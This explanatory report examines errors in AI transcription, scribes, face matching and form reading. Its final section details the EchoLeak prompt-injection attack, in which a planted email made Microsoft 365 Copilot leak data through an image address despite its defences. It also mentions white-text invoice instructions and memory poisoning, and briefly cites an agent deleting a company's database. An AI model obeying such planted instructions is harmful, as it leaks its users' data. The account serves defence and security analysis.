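The problem does not seem to be specific to OpenAI, although Koenecke and colleagues believed in 2024 that it was. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested several recognisers on recordings of noise, for which the correct output is no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, Funasr-ASR for 29.3%, and the researchers' own model for 4.5%. The researchers assembled the test set and had a model to promote, so the size of their model's lead is less convincing than the other models' failures.

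Whisper still has the problem too. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), its large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings, often a repeated acknowledgement or a phrase typical of subtitles. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so a defect can spread to products that don't carry Whisper's name.

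These percentages can't be compared with the 1.4% from 2023, because the segments behind that figure contained speech and these recordings contain none. A medical appointment has stretches with and without speech. One partial remedy is to use ordinary software to detect and remove the stretches when nobody is talking before the audio reaches the recogniser.

Detecting invented text after transcription is harder. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański et al., 2026) tests several ways of doing this on Whisper's transcripts of real speech. Methods that examine the text performed worse without a human transcript for comparison, which a clinic that bought an AI scribe won't have. Among the methods that need no human transcript, reading Whisper's internal states worked best. Researchers can do this because Whisper's weights are public, but customers of a closed service generally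 can't.

### Errors in medical notes

Clinics have used Whisper for years. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 Associated Press report that Nabla, an AI scribe built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits. Even a flawless transcript wouldn't guarantee a correct note, because the model that summarises it also makes errors.

The largest count of invented text comes from Asgari and colleagues, whose results appear in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written in 18 experimental set-ups. They found that 1.47% of the sentences were invented, and 44% of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%. If inventions were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853^30). Commercial products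 may do better or worse than these set-ups.

Evidence from products in use is less exact. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a hospital trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including drug allergies, weights and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. A fifth of those said it happened frequently. The 47% includes anyone who saw invented content even once, possibly over months of use, so it is not the share of notes that contained it. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all of them.

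In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the scribe seldom invented or omitted information, and doctors considered it safe as long as they examined each note before submitting it. However, the doctors audited their own notes, and a busy doctor may miss the same error both when writing a note and when auditing it. Independent checking is also difficult, according to the study, because the models are proprietary.

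### Accents, disabilities and Amazon's service card

Error rates also differ between speakers. Mei and colleagues compared six services, including Amazon's, on interviews with people with and without aphasia. Every service had a higher error rate for people with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The average error rate was 7% for people without aphasia. It was 13% for people with fluent aphasia, who speak in full sentences but use some wrong words, and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. African American speakers had an error rate 4.9 points higher than white speakers after the researchers adjusted for aphasia, age, education and recording quality. The transcripts date from October 2023, so today's products may have smaller gaps.

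Even the ranking of the services depended on how thoroughly researchers cleaned up the service's transcript and the reference transcript before counting errors, for example by deleting "um" and half-finished words. On speakers with aphasia, Whisper made fewer errors than Amazon after light cleaning but more after thorough cleaning. A vendor can therefore choose the cleaning method that gives it the most favorable error rate to publish.

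Amazon's service card gives an error rate of 0.9% for native speakers of English and 4.8% for non-native speakers, measured on recordings of people reading aloud. In a 1,000-word appointment, that would be about 9 wrong words for native speakers and 48 for non-native speakers. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, because people reading aloud seldom interrupt each other or trail off. Amazon grouped the speakers by ancestry, gender and regional dialect, so the card has no figure for people with speech disorders. The previous card, AWS's *Amazon Transcribe* (2024), reported a different measure on a different dataset (at least 92% word accuracy in each of 65 groups), so a customer can't tell from the two cards whether the gaps have narrowed.

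The current card is less clear about invented text. AWS writes that Transcribe "does not produce hallucinated, fabricated, or novel content", but also warns that long stretches without speech may produce "spurious words". The 2023 tests support the first statement with respect to whole invented sentences, but Amazon has updated the service since. A hospital should include some silence in its own tests.

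The card leaves much of the work to the customer, who has to:

- get any necessary consent from the speakers, both for the recording and for its processing by a cloud service;
- test the service on its own recordings, and preferably retest it regularly, because Amazon makes routine changes to the models without notice;
- add human oversight where a transcript could affect someone's rights, finances, job or access to services.

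Amazon's process certificate covers Transcribe, but it doesn't relieve a hospital of any of these duties.

### Lawsuits over recorded voices

US federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, while California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The main California case concerns Otter.ai, whose notetaker joins online meetings and transcribes them. Justin Brewer, a California resident, sued the company in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool*, 2025), and a court later combined several suits into one. The plaintiffs allege that Otter recorded people who had not consented and used the recordings to train its models.

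According to a summary by the law firm Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Otter's two main defences were that it only provides a service for the meeting's host, so it is not an outsider listening in, and that the plaintiffs suffered no concrete injury. In August 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee rejected both arguments at this stage, without deciding whether the allegations are true. The plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own business, which could make it an eavesdropper under California law. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reported that Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

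This reasoning also matters to Transcribe's customers. Amazon may use their content to improve its service unless they opt out, so a hospital that opts out leaves a plaintiff with one fewer argument.

Granola, a rival notetaker, captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola can notify participants, but only if the customer turns the notices on. The plaintiff in a July 2026 suit had never used Granola but attended a meeting with someone who did. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that under the federal one-party rule, one person's consent is no defence if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong.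 The plaintiff argues that breaking California's law is such a wrong.

Some defendants have won dismissals. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a wiretapping claim against the phone platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental (Holland & Knight, 2026). In July another court dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

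In several medical cases, patients have sued the healthcare provider, the scribe vendor's customer. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025 over a scribe made by Abridge. KPBS (2025) reported that he discovered the recording by reading the notes from a July appointment. According to the lawsuit, the notes falsely stated both that he had been told about the recording and that he had consented to it. ArcaMax reported that Sharp declined to comment on the case but said patient safety and privacy were its top priorities.

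Patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare filed a similar suit in April 2026. Abridge is not a defendant, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted, but the complaint relies heavily on the transfer of recordings to Abridge's servers. More suits followed in November. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one that relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) describes another, against Dayton Children's Hospital, in which the plaintiffs allege that the hospital let Abridge use recordings to improve its products.

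### Checking a note against the recording

The architecture firm's bookkeeper could check the chatbot's payment date against the invoice, but a patient may never see the note an AI scribe drafts. If the note wrongly records that she stopped taking her tablets, a doctor at another hospital may change her treatment because of it years later, and she would have no reason to suspect an error in the note.

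The recording may also be gone by then. When Transcribe processes live audio, AWS stores neither the audio nor the text after the session ends, so nobody can check what the patient said unless the hospital saved its own copy. When Transcribe processes stored files, the hospital decides how long to keep them.

Deleting recordings quickly protects patients' privacy, and the lawsuits give hospitals another reason to do so. But deletion also destroys the best evidence of an error. In Saucedo's case, a complete recording of the appointment could show whether anyone asked for consent. A hospital could keep the audio in its own storage until the patient has had a few weeks to read and correct the note, and forbid the vendor from using the audio for anything else.

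## Face matching and document reading: who sets the confidence threshold

Services that match faces or read forms return a confidence score with each result, as Amazon Transcribe does with each word. A company that uses such a service usually applies a threshold, the lowest score its system accepts. The vendor often supplies a default, which the customer can keep or change. The threshold determines how many errors get through and how many results a person has to check.

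### How a threshold works

Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, finds the face in each of two photographs, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a list of numbers. It then compares the two lists and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. A customer can compare two faces, such as those in a selfie and a passport photograph, or search a collection for one face.

AWS leaves it to the customer's software, staff or both to decide whether two photographs show the same person, according to *Rekognition face matching*, its service card for the October 2024 version. The card's examples are a threshold of 95 for checking identities and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos, where a mistake does little harm.

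A similarity score of 80 does not mean there is an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person, and the same score may mean something quite different in another product. A customer can still rely on the direction of the trade-off. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, in which the system treats two people as one, and raising it produces more misses, in which the system fails to recognise someone who is in the collection.

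The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a collection of about 180,000 faces and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 searches for people in the collection | False matches per 1,000 searches for people outside it |
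|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds about seven more people in every 100 searches but also produces some false matches. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds fewer than one more person per 100 searches, and almost a third of searches for people outside the collection then return a stranger. The test photographs were mostly clear, so police using security camera images should expect worse results at every threshold.

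The size of the collection matters too. iBeta, an outside laboratory, tested Rekognition at a threshold of 95 on sharp, well-lit photographs of six demographic groups. In the group with the most false matches, the rate was about 1.2 per million comparisons, which is negligible when a door camera compares one face with one employee's photograph. But a search of 25,000 faces makes 25,000 comparisons. At the same rate, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 3%:

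1 − (1 − 0.0000012)^25,000 ≈ 0.03

An earlier test of other police software showed the same effect. Computer Weekly reported that, at the same threshold, the software made one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 faces and one per 60,000 with a smaller watchlist.

### The Rekognition test of 2018

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaign group, ran a search of this kind in 2018, when Amazon was marketing Rekognition to police. It searched 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs for every member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings, at a total cost of $12.33. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that the software matched 28 members with arrest photographs of other people.

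The 28 falsely matched members were about 5% of the 535 in Congress. Eleven of them, or nearly 40%, were people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. If the errors had been spread evenly, five or six of the 28 would have been people of color. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time, though 28 cases are too few to show how big the difference between groups was.

The default threshold was 80%. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) replied for Amazon that 80% suits many general uses but not public safety, for which the company recommended 99%. A higher threshold would very probably have removed many of the 28 matches. The ACLU also didn't have anyone review the matches, which a police force should do, so the test measured what the software returned at its default setting, not how often police would accuse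 the wrong person.

However, Amazon's advice to police had been inconsistent. According to *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, an earlier Amazon blog post about a police customer used a threshold of 85 in its example. On the day Amazon replied to the ACLU, a spokesperson recommended at least 95 and the blog post recommended 99.

The only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used no threshold. Deputies got five possible matches for every search, however weak, and did not see the scores, according to a 2019 Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. The sheriff's office told Gizmodo that it treated the results as leads and that investigators could not act on a lead alone. The office had a reasonable case for not using a 99% threshold, since one of its slides showed a correct match that scored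 only 96.03. Amazon had helped design this arrangement, according to POGO, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that ignoring the 99% recommendation was not irresponsible use.

Amazon set the default confidence threshold in the ACLU's test, and the ACLU kept it on purpose. A general-purpose service can't have a default that suits both holiday videos and murder investigations. If a police force kept the default too, it would bear most of the responsibility, because it knows what will happen to a person who matches, chooses the photographs, and can change the threshold with one setting.

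But Amazon was also partly responsible, because it knew that police were using the service and itself considered the default threshold wrong for them. It could easily have required every customer who searches a collection of faces to enter a threshold. AWS's later advice still leaves the choice to the customer and recommends 99 where accuracy is important. The moratorium on police use of face matching in criminal investigations, noted on the 2024 service card, is a stronger measure because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right number.

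Amazon's ISO/IEC 42001 certification does little to settle who sets the confidence threshold. Rekognition was not among the four services in the original announcement, and the standard sets no threshold for any service.

### Rite Aid and its two vendors

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case that put the responsibility on the company that bought the technology, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face matching technology from two other companies to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The system compared camera images of everyone who came in with a database of at least tens of thousands of images, and sent an alert to employees' phones when a match scored above the threshold.

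According to the FTC (2023), Rite Aid chose the threshold in consultation with its vendors. Employees generally did not see the confidence score, so an alert that barely passed the threshold looked the same as a near-certain one. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications, and Rite Aid did not ask either vendor for test results before using the product.

Many of the database images were blurred or badly lit, so a better threshold would not have solved every problem. One image that employees added in the Bronx in May 2020 produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match". Elsewhere, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

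These are the FTC's allegations, which Rite Aid settled without a trial. The company told The Record that the allegations concerned a pilot it ran in a limited number of stores and ended before the investigation began. According to the FTC, the settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company must also delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell its vendors to do the same.

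The FTC sued only Rite Aid. It did not need a law on AI because it could rely on a general ban on unfair business practices. Its central complaint was that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to foresee, test for and track errors. The vendor's disclaimer did not protect Rite Aid from the FTC, though it may have protected the vendor from claims by Rite Aid. A company that buys an agent under similar terms could be in the same position as Rite Aid.

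### The British police change their threshold

British police forces run about 25,000 searches a month on roughly 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The national police leadership has some control over the confidence threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

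Some of the lost matches would have been wrong and some right, and the two percentages do not show how many of each. The forces' complaint is plausible, since a blurred security camera image may score low even when it shows the right person. But in the laboratory's tests, false matches at the lower setting were much more common for Black women than for Black men or white women. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people outside the collection returned a false match for 0.1% of white women, 0.4% of Black men and 9.9% of Black women. At 0.90 there were no false matches for any group, but the software found only 87% of the Black people who were in the collection, compared with 91% of the white people and 98% of the Asian people.

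The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the reporters which threshold was in use. However, the Home Office has published that, at the operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results. The real database is about 100 times the size of the test database, which would tend to raise the number of false matches.

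A false match in these searches harms someone whose custody photograph is on file, not the person in the security footage. The person on file may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

### Accuracy and rules in 2025 and 2026

Newer software is better. The police were still running a version released in 2020, which the vendor had since updated several times (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups. In tests by the US standards institute NIST in early 2026, even a product ranked near the middle of more than 350 missed about 1.1% of true matches between border photographs, at a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons (Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses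 with updated algorithm*).

Live systems, which scan people as they walk past, can also do well. London's police reported one false alert among almost half a million faces in a Croydon pilot. However, Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* noted in June 2026 that the police had not released the full evaluation.

As of May 2026, Britain had no legal standard for thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64 for live systems and the Home Office has adopted that figure, but police forces may go lower. Suffolk's force, which uses different software, aims for 0.55 or above. An authorised officer may approve a lower setting, for example to look for suspects straight after a terrorist attack (PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record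 police use live facial recognition*). This is sensible in one respect, because a named person has to justify the change. A government consultation on a new legal framework ended in February 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office.

Oversight also depends on regulators being told about problems. The police chiefs knew about the bias in September 2024, but the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this delay disappointing.

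### Errors in a form-reading pipeline

Amazon Textract, which the company's AI certificate covers, returns a confidence score for each form field. In a typical pipeline, the software accepts fields that score above a threshold and sends the others to a person.

Suppose a bookkeeping bureau handles 1,000 invoices a month for firms like the architects', with 20 fields on each. If the service reads each field correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the calculation is the same as for an agent that takes 20 steps, and about 18% of invoices contain at least one error. That is about 180 invoices a month, although only one field in 100 is wrong. If human review removes 70% of the field errors, the error rate per field falls from 1% to 0.3%, and the share of invoices with an error falls to about 6%:

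1 − 0.997^20 ≈ 0.06

Errors are rarely independent. A creased page or a bad scan can spoil ten fields at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer invoices. With the same 1% error rate per field, the share of invoices with an error could range from 1%, if every bad invoice were wrong in all 20 fields, to 20%, if no invoice had more than one error. The 18% is therefore close to the worst case. Concentrated errors are also easier to deal with, because the bureau can ask for a new scan.

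Errors can also depend on the supplier, which is harder to notice. If one supplier prints its order number where others print the invoice number, the service may misread every invoice from that supplier. An average error rate over all suppliers would hide this, so the bureau should also count errors by supplier.

The 70% depends on wrong fields scoring below the threshold and on reviewers noticing the errors. If 80% of wrong fields score below the threshold, reviewers must correct seven out of eight of them to reach 70%. If they correct only half, about 11% of invoices still contain an error. Even perfect reviewers would leave errors in about 4% of invoices, because they would never see the wrong fields that scored above the threshold.

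The bureau could raise the threshold to catch more errors, but its reviewers would then also see more correct fields. About 200 of the 20,000 fields in a month are wrong. Suppose one threshold sends 1,000 fields to review, including 160 of the wrong ones, and a higher one sends 4,000, including 185. The bureau would be paying for 3,000 more checks to find at most 25 more errors. More than 95% of the fields the reviewers saw would be correct, which makes it easy to stop looking carefully.

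Setting a different threshold for each field makes more sense, because a wrong digit in a supplier's postcode rarely matters, while one in the bank account number can send €4,800 to a stranger. The bureau could accept postcodes with fairly low scores and have a person check every account number that differs from the supplier's record, whatever its score.

The bureau also decides who the reviewers are. Amazon sells a review service called Augmented AI, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image* lists three choices of reviewer for images, which are the customer's own staff, outside vendors or a pool of more than 500,000 independent contractors. Contractors might be fine for holiday photographs, but the bureau would have to consider whether its clients had agreed to let strangers read invoices with bank details.

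### A general model in place of the form reader

The bureau might replace the form reader with a general language model that can also read images. Such models often handle unfamiliar layouts better, and the bureau could describe the fields it wants in a sentence instead of configuring each form. But the pipeline relies on the form reader's confidence scores, and a general model may not provide any.

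A developer can prompt the model for a confidence score on each field, and some vendors also expose the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. Either score may be poorly calibrated, so fields scored at 95% may not be right about 95% of the time. The bureau has to test calibration on its own invoices, and checking high scores takes a large sample. If it hand-checks 300 fields scored at 99% and the score is accurate, it should expect only about three errors, too few to distinguish 99% from 98% reliably.

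A general model may also fill in text that isn't there. If a coffee stain covers the due date, a form reader will probably return a blank or a few characters with a low score, and the field will go to a person. A general model may instead write a date 30 days after the invoice date, because many invoices are due then. Like the invented sentence in a medical transcript, the date doesn't look wrong. The model might even misread one amount and then change the total to match, so the pipeline's check on the sum passes.

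A general model might also follow instructions printed on the page, such as a line of white text about a new bank account, which a form reader would only copy or miss.

One remedy is to keep the form reader and run it alongside the general model. The bureau can require the general model to give the position of each value on the page, and reject the value if the form reader finds no text at that position. It can also send every disagreement between the two to a person, which replaces some of the information the scores provided. Both readers may still make the same mistake on a smudged digit, so agreement doesn't prove that a field is right.

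### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Human review worked poorly in several of the face-matching cases. Rite Aid's employees were supposed to compare the two photographs in each alert before acting. In one case, the system matched a Black woman to an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the match was wrong.

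Rite Aid's policy called for only one to two hours of training, which hardly mentioned false matches, and the company seldom checked that employees had taken it. Employees were meant to call out the suspect's name as a check, but most entries in the database had no name. They recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. When the instruction with an alert was only to observe a customer or offer service, employees recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them.

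Police have more training and stricter procedures, but these don't always work either. In Jacksonville, Florida, police made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*). In New York, police ran about a third of some 26,000 searches without a supervisor's check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). CaraComp sells face-matching software, so its figure needs confirmation from the police or the city.

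In the British system, a trained operator compares the faces, and then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The Home Office relies on these checks as the main safeguard against the software's bias, but the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. That is some evidence that the checks work, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match. When the data protection regulator audited police forces in 2026, it found compliance inconsistent and called for better training and clearer senior oversight of the staff who use face matching (Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*).

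None of these cases gives the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the bureau needs for its 70%. Comparing an account number with a scan is also easier than comparing two strangers' faces, so the bureau's staff may do much better than the officers. But they may check hundreds of correct fields between errors, and a person who approves an agent's payments one after another may also see hundreds of correct ones between errors.

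The bureau can itself measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding invoices with known errors to the review queue, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers correct 35 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 70% of the errors they see. If the threshold sends them 80% of the wrong fields, review removes only 56% of all errors, and about 8% of invoices still go out with at least one error.

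## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Binance: outsiders misusing a company's AI tools

Outsiders can deliberately turn a company's AI tools against it by planting text for a model to read or by taking over the computer of someone authorized to use them. In 2025 researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, disclose a company's data. In October 2026 thieves used one of Binance's AI tools while stealing about $6.3 billion from the company, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

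### How an email could make Copilot leak data

Copilot works inside Microsoft's office programs, such as Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee can open, adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt and writes an answer. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found a flaw in this process and named it EchoLeak.

Suppose the architecture firm had been using Copilot in early 2025. An attack would have gone roughly like this:

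1. An outsider sends one of the architects an email containing an instruction meant for the model. Nothing happens yet.
2. Some days later, the architect asks Copilot what fee the firm agreed for a school extension. Copilot finds the fee agreement, but it also picks up the outsider's email.
3. The model treats the instruction in the email as part of its task. It adds an image to its answer, and the image's web address contains the confidential fee.
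4. The architect's software tries to load the image from the outsider's server. The request includes the full address, so the outsider now has the fee.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, calls this a "zero-click" attack because the architect doesn't have to click on anything in the email or in Copilot's answer. She does have to use Copilot, and the study assumes that the victim asks it something at least occasionally, which is a safe assumption at a firm that pays for it.

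The outsider had no account at the firm and could not question Copilot directly, but the planted text still reached the model, which acted on it with the architect's access to files. Aim Labs called the technique an "LLM scope violation", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The rule endorsed by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre would prevent this, because a model reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's privileges.

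According to the case study, Copilot's existing defences included a classifier (a model trained to spot planted instructions), a filter that removed outside links from answers, and browser settings that blocked content from unapproved websites. Aim Labs found a way past all three. An attacker needs only one such route, even if the defences may well have stopped many simpler attacks.

The attack also required little autonomy. Copilot searched, answered and displayed the result, which is closer to a pipeline than to an agent that picks its own steps. A company that only does security reviews of products sold as "agents" would have missed the attack.

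### Severity and the fix

EchoLeak is catalogued as software vulnerability CVE-2025-32711. It scored 9.3 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, a critical rating, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). The score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not how many attacks took place. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. The case study's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked against a product on sale, not because it had victims.

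The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. Microsoft runs the service and could look for signs of an attack, but the architect would probably have noticed at most an odd image in an answer.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, as Information Security Buzz noted, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft made the change there. This is an advantage of a finished application. If each customer had been running its own copy, some would still have had the flaw a year later.

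The disadvantage is that customers could do little themselves. Microsoft knew of the flaw for about four months before they did, and during that time they had no reason to switch Copilot off for their most sensitive work. They also couldn't easily check the fix. With ordinary software, customers can compare their version with the one in the public vulnerability record, but the GCVE record for this flaw lists Microsoft 365 Copilot with a dash in place of a version number, so they have to rely on Microsoft's statement that the flaw is fixed.

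Vendors normally keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, which protects customers from attackers who would read the announcement. But four months is a long time for a critical flaw, and longer than the 90 days many security researchers allow a vendor.

Customers did bear part of the risk, because Microsoft's shared responsibility model leaves them responsible for their accounts and data. Copilot can read whatever the employee can open, so if every architect at the firm can open the payroll folder, a leak through any one of them could expose everyone's salary.

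### Private data, outside text and a way out

Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product. The programmer Simon Willison considered it less novel in a blog post written the day Aim Labs published (Willison, 2025). He had seen much the same kind of theft in a dozen other products, though the victim usually had to click a link. He attributes all of these cases to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

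The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since adopted the idea. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists the three parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content here means any text an outsider could have written, including most email and nearly all web pages.

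| Product | Private data | Text from outsiders | A way to send information out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that sees only pasted text | What the user pastes | What the user pastes | None, if the answer is plain text |
| Copilot before the fix | The employee's emails and files | Incoming email | Images in the answer |
| Invoice agent | Mailbox and accounting records | Invoices and supplier emails | Email and payments |

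A doctored invoice can make the chatbot give a false answer, but the chatbot can't look up the firm's other contracts, and its output goes only to the bookkeeper's screen.

This protection comes from what surrounds the model, so a vendor can remove it without changing the model. A chat window that loads images from any web address can send data out. If the vendor then connects it to the user's mailbox, the chatbot has all three parts, even if it looks the same to the user. EchoLeak is a good reason to count images and link previews as ways to send data out, although few people would think of them as tools.

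The condition describes data theft and doesn't cover every harm. A fraudster who plants a new account number in an invoice doesn't need to learn anything private, because the agent only has to read the invoice and be able to pay. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, as when one deleted the database of a company called PocketOS.

### Taking one part away

Since nobody can yet make a model that reliably ignores planted instructions, the Forum describes a simpler precaution of forbidding any one agent from having all three parts at once. For an email agent, it suggests letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders, limiting which parts of the inbox it can see, or letting it write only to approved recipients. The Forum adds that such limits may make the agent less useful.

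Each of these restrictions would cause a different problem for the architecture firm. An agent that reads only trusted senders' mail would ignore every new client, and it could still receive a planted instruction from a supplier whose account had been hacked. Limiting the agent to a folder of invoices would keep contracts and salaries out of reach, but the agent could then no longer check an invoice against the contract. A list of approved recipients would probably be the least disruptive, since the firm pays mostly the same suppliers each month and the bookkeeper could add new ones by hand.

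The Forum calls limits like these deterministic controls when ordinary software enforces them outside the model. It contrasts them with probabilistic controls, such as Copilot's classifier, which make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out.

CaMeL, one of the designs the Forum describes, aims to be as firm as a fixed limit while still letting the agent use its data. Suppose an architect asks the agent to tell the roofing contractor when the warranty expires. CaMeL first converts her request into a short program in a restricted language similar to Python. The program might find the warranty, extract the date, look up the contractor's address in the firm's contacts and send an email. Separate software, called an interpreter, then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

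Suppose the warranty letter contains an instruction to send the fee schedule to a stranger. The instruction can't add a step, because the steps came from the architect's request. The interpreter can also block sending anything to an address that came from a letter instead of the contact list. But the letter could still contain a false expiry date, which CaMeL would pass on unchanged. CaMeL is also poorly suited to requests such as "do what the contractor asks in his last email", because the right steps depend on an outsider's text. Agents are attractive partly because they can handle such requests.

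The Forum doubts that deterministic controls alone can balance security and usefulness well, and suggests adding probabilistic ones. It also mentions that some developers stop their agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, a narrower measure that suits cases like EchoLeak. An address containing a stolen fee is new, so it wouldn't be in the index, while most links that an agent has good reason to open would be.

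Asking a person to approve risky actions, another common safeguard, would have done little against EchoLeak. A vendor might ask for approval before sending an email or making a payment, but few would think to ask before displaying a picture. A user who had to approve every picture would also soon stop reading the requests. The Forum raises the same worry about approvals in general, which some users "may ignore or passively click through".

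### Measuring how often attacks succeed

The success rate of prompt injection depends on the attacker as well as the agent, so no single percentage describes it. In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that many agent security issues still lacked standard benchmarks or methods of testing with simulated attacks. Vendors' figures are therefore hard to compare, and even an accurate one can mislead.

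Take the vendor that added an email tool to its document service and planted instructions in 200 letters as a test. If three of the letters caused an unrequested email, the success rate was 1.5%. An outsider who sent 100 such letters, each with an independent 1.5% chance, would succeed at least once about 78% of the time:

1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 0.78

Finding no successes in a test of 200 letters would not rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 1.5%, a test of that size would still produce no successes about 5% of the time.

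Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers drop wording that fails and reuse wording that works, which usually helps them. Copilot is widely sold, so anyone can buy it and practise on their own account, and a message that works there will probably work on other customers too. An average over 200 test letters is therefore a poor guide to the one letter a determined attacker would eventually send, but a better guide to careless, mass-produced attacks, which are likely to be more common.

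The test also has to run long enough to catch delayed attacks. The EchoLeak email did nothing until the employee asked a question. The Forum warns that planted text can enter an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one task to the next, and affect its decisions long after the message is gone. A tester who looked only at the agent's next action would wrongly conclude that both attacks had failed.

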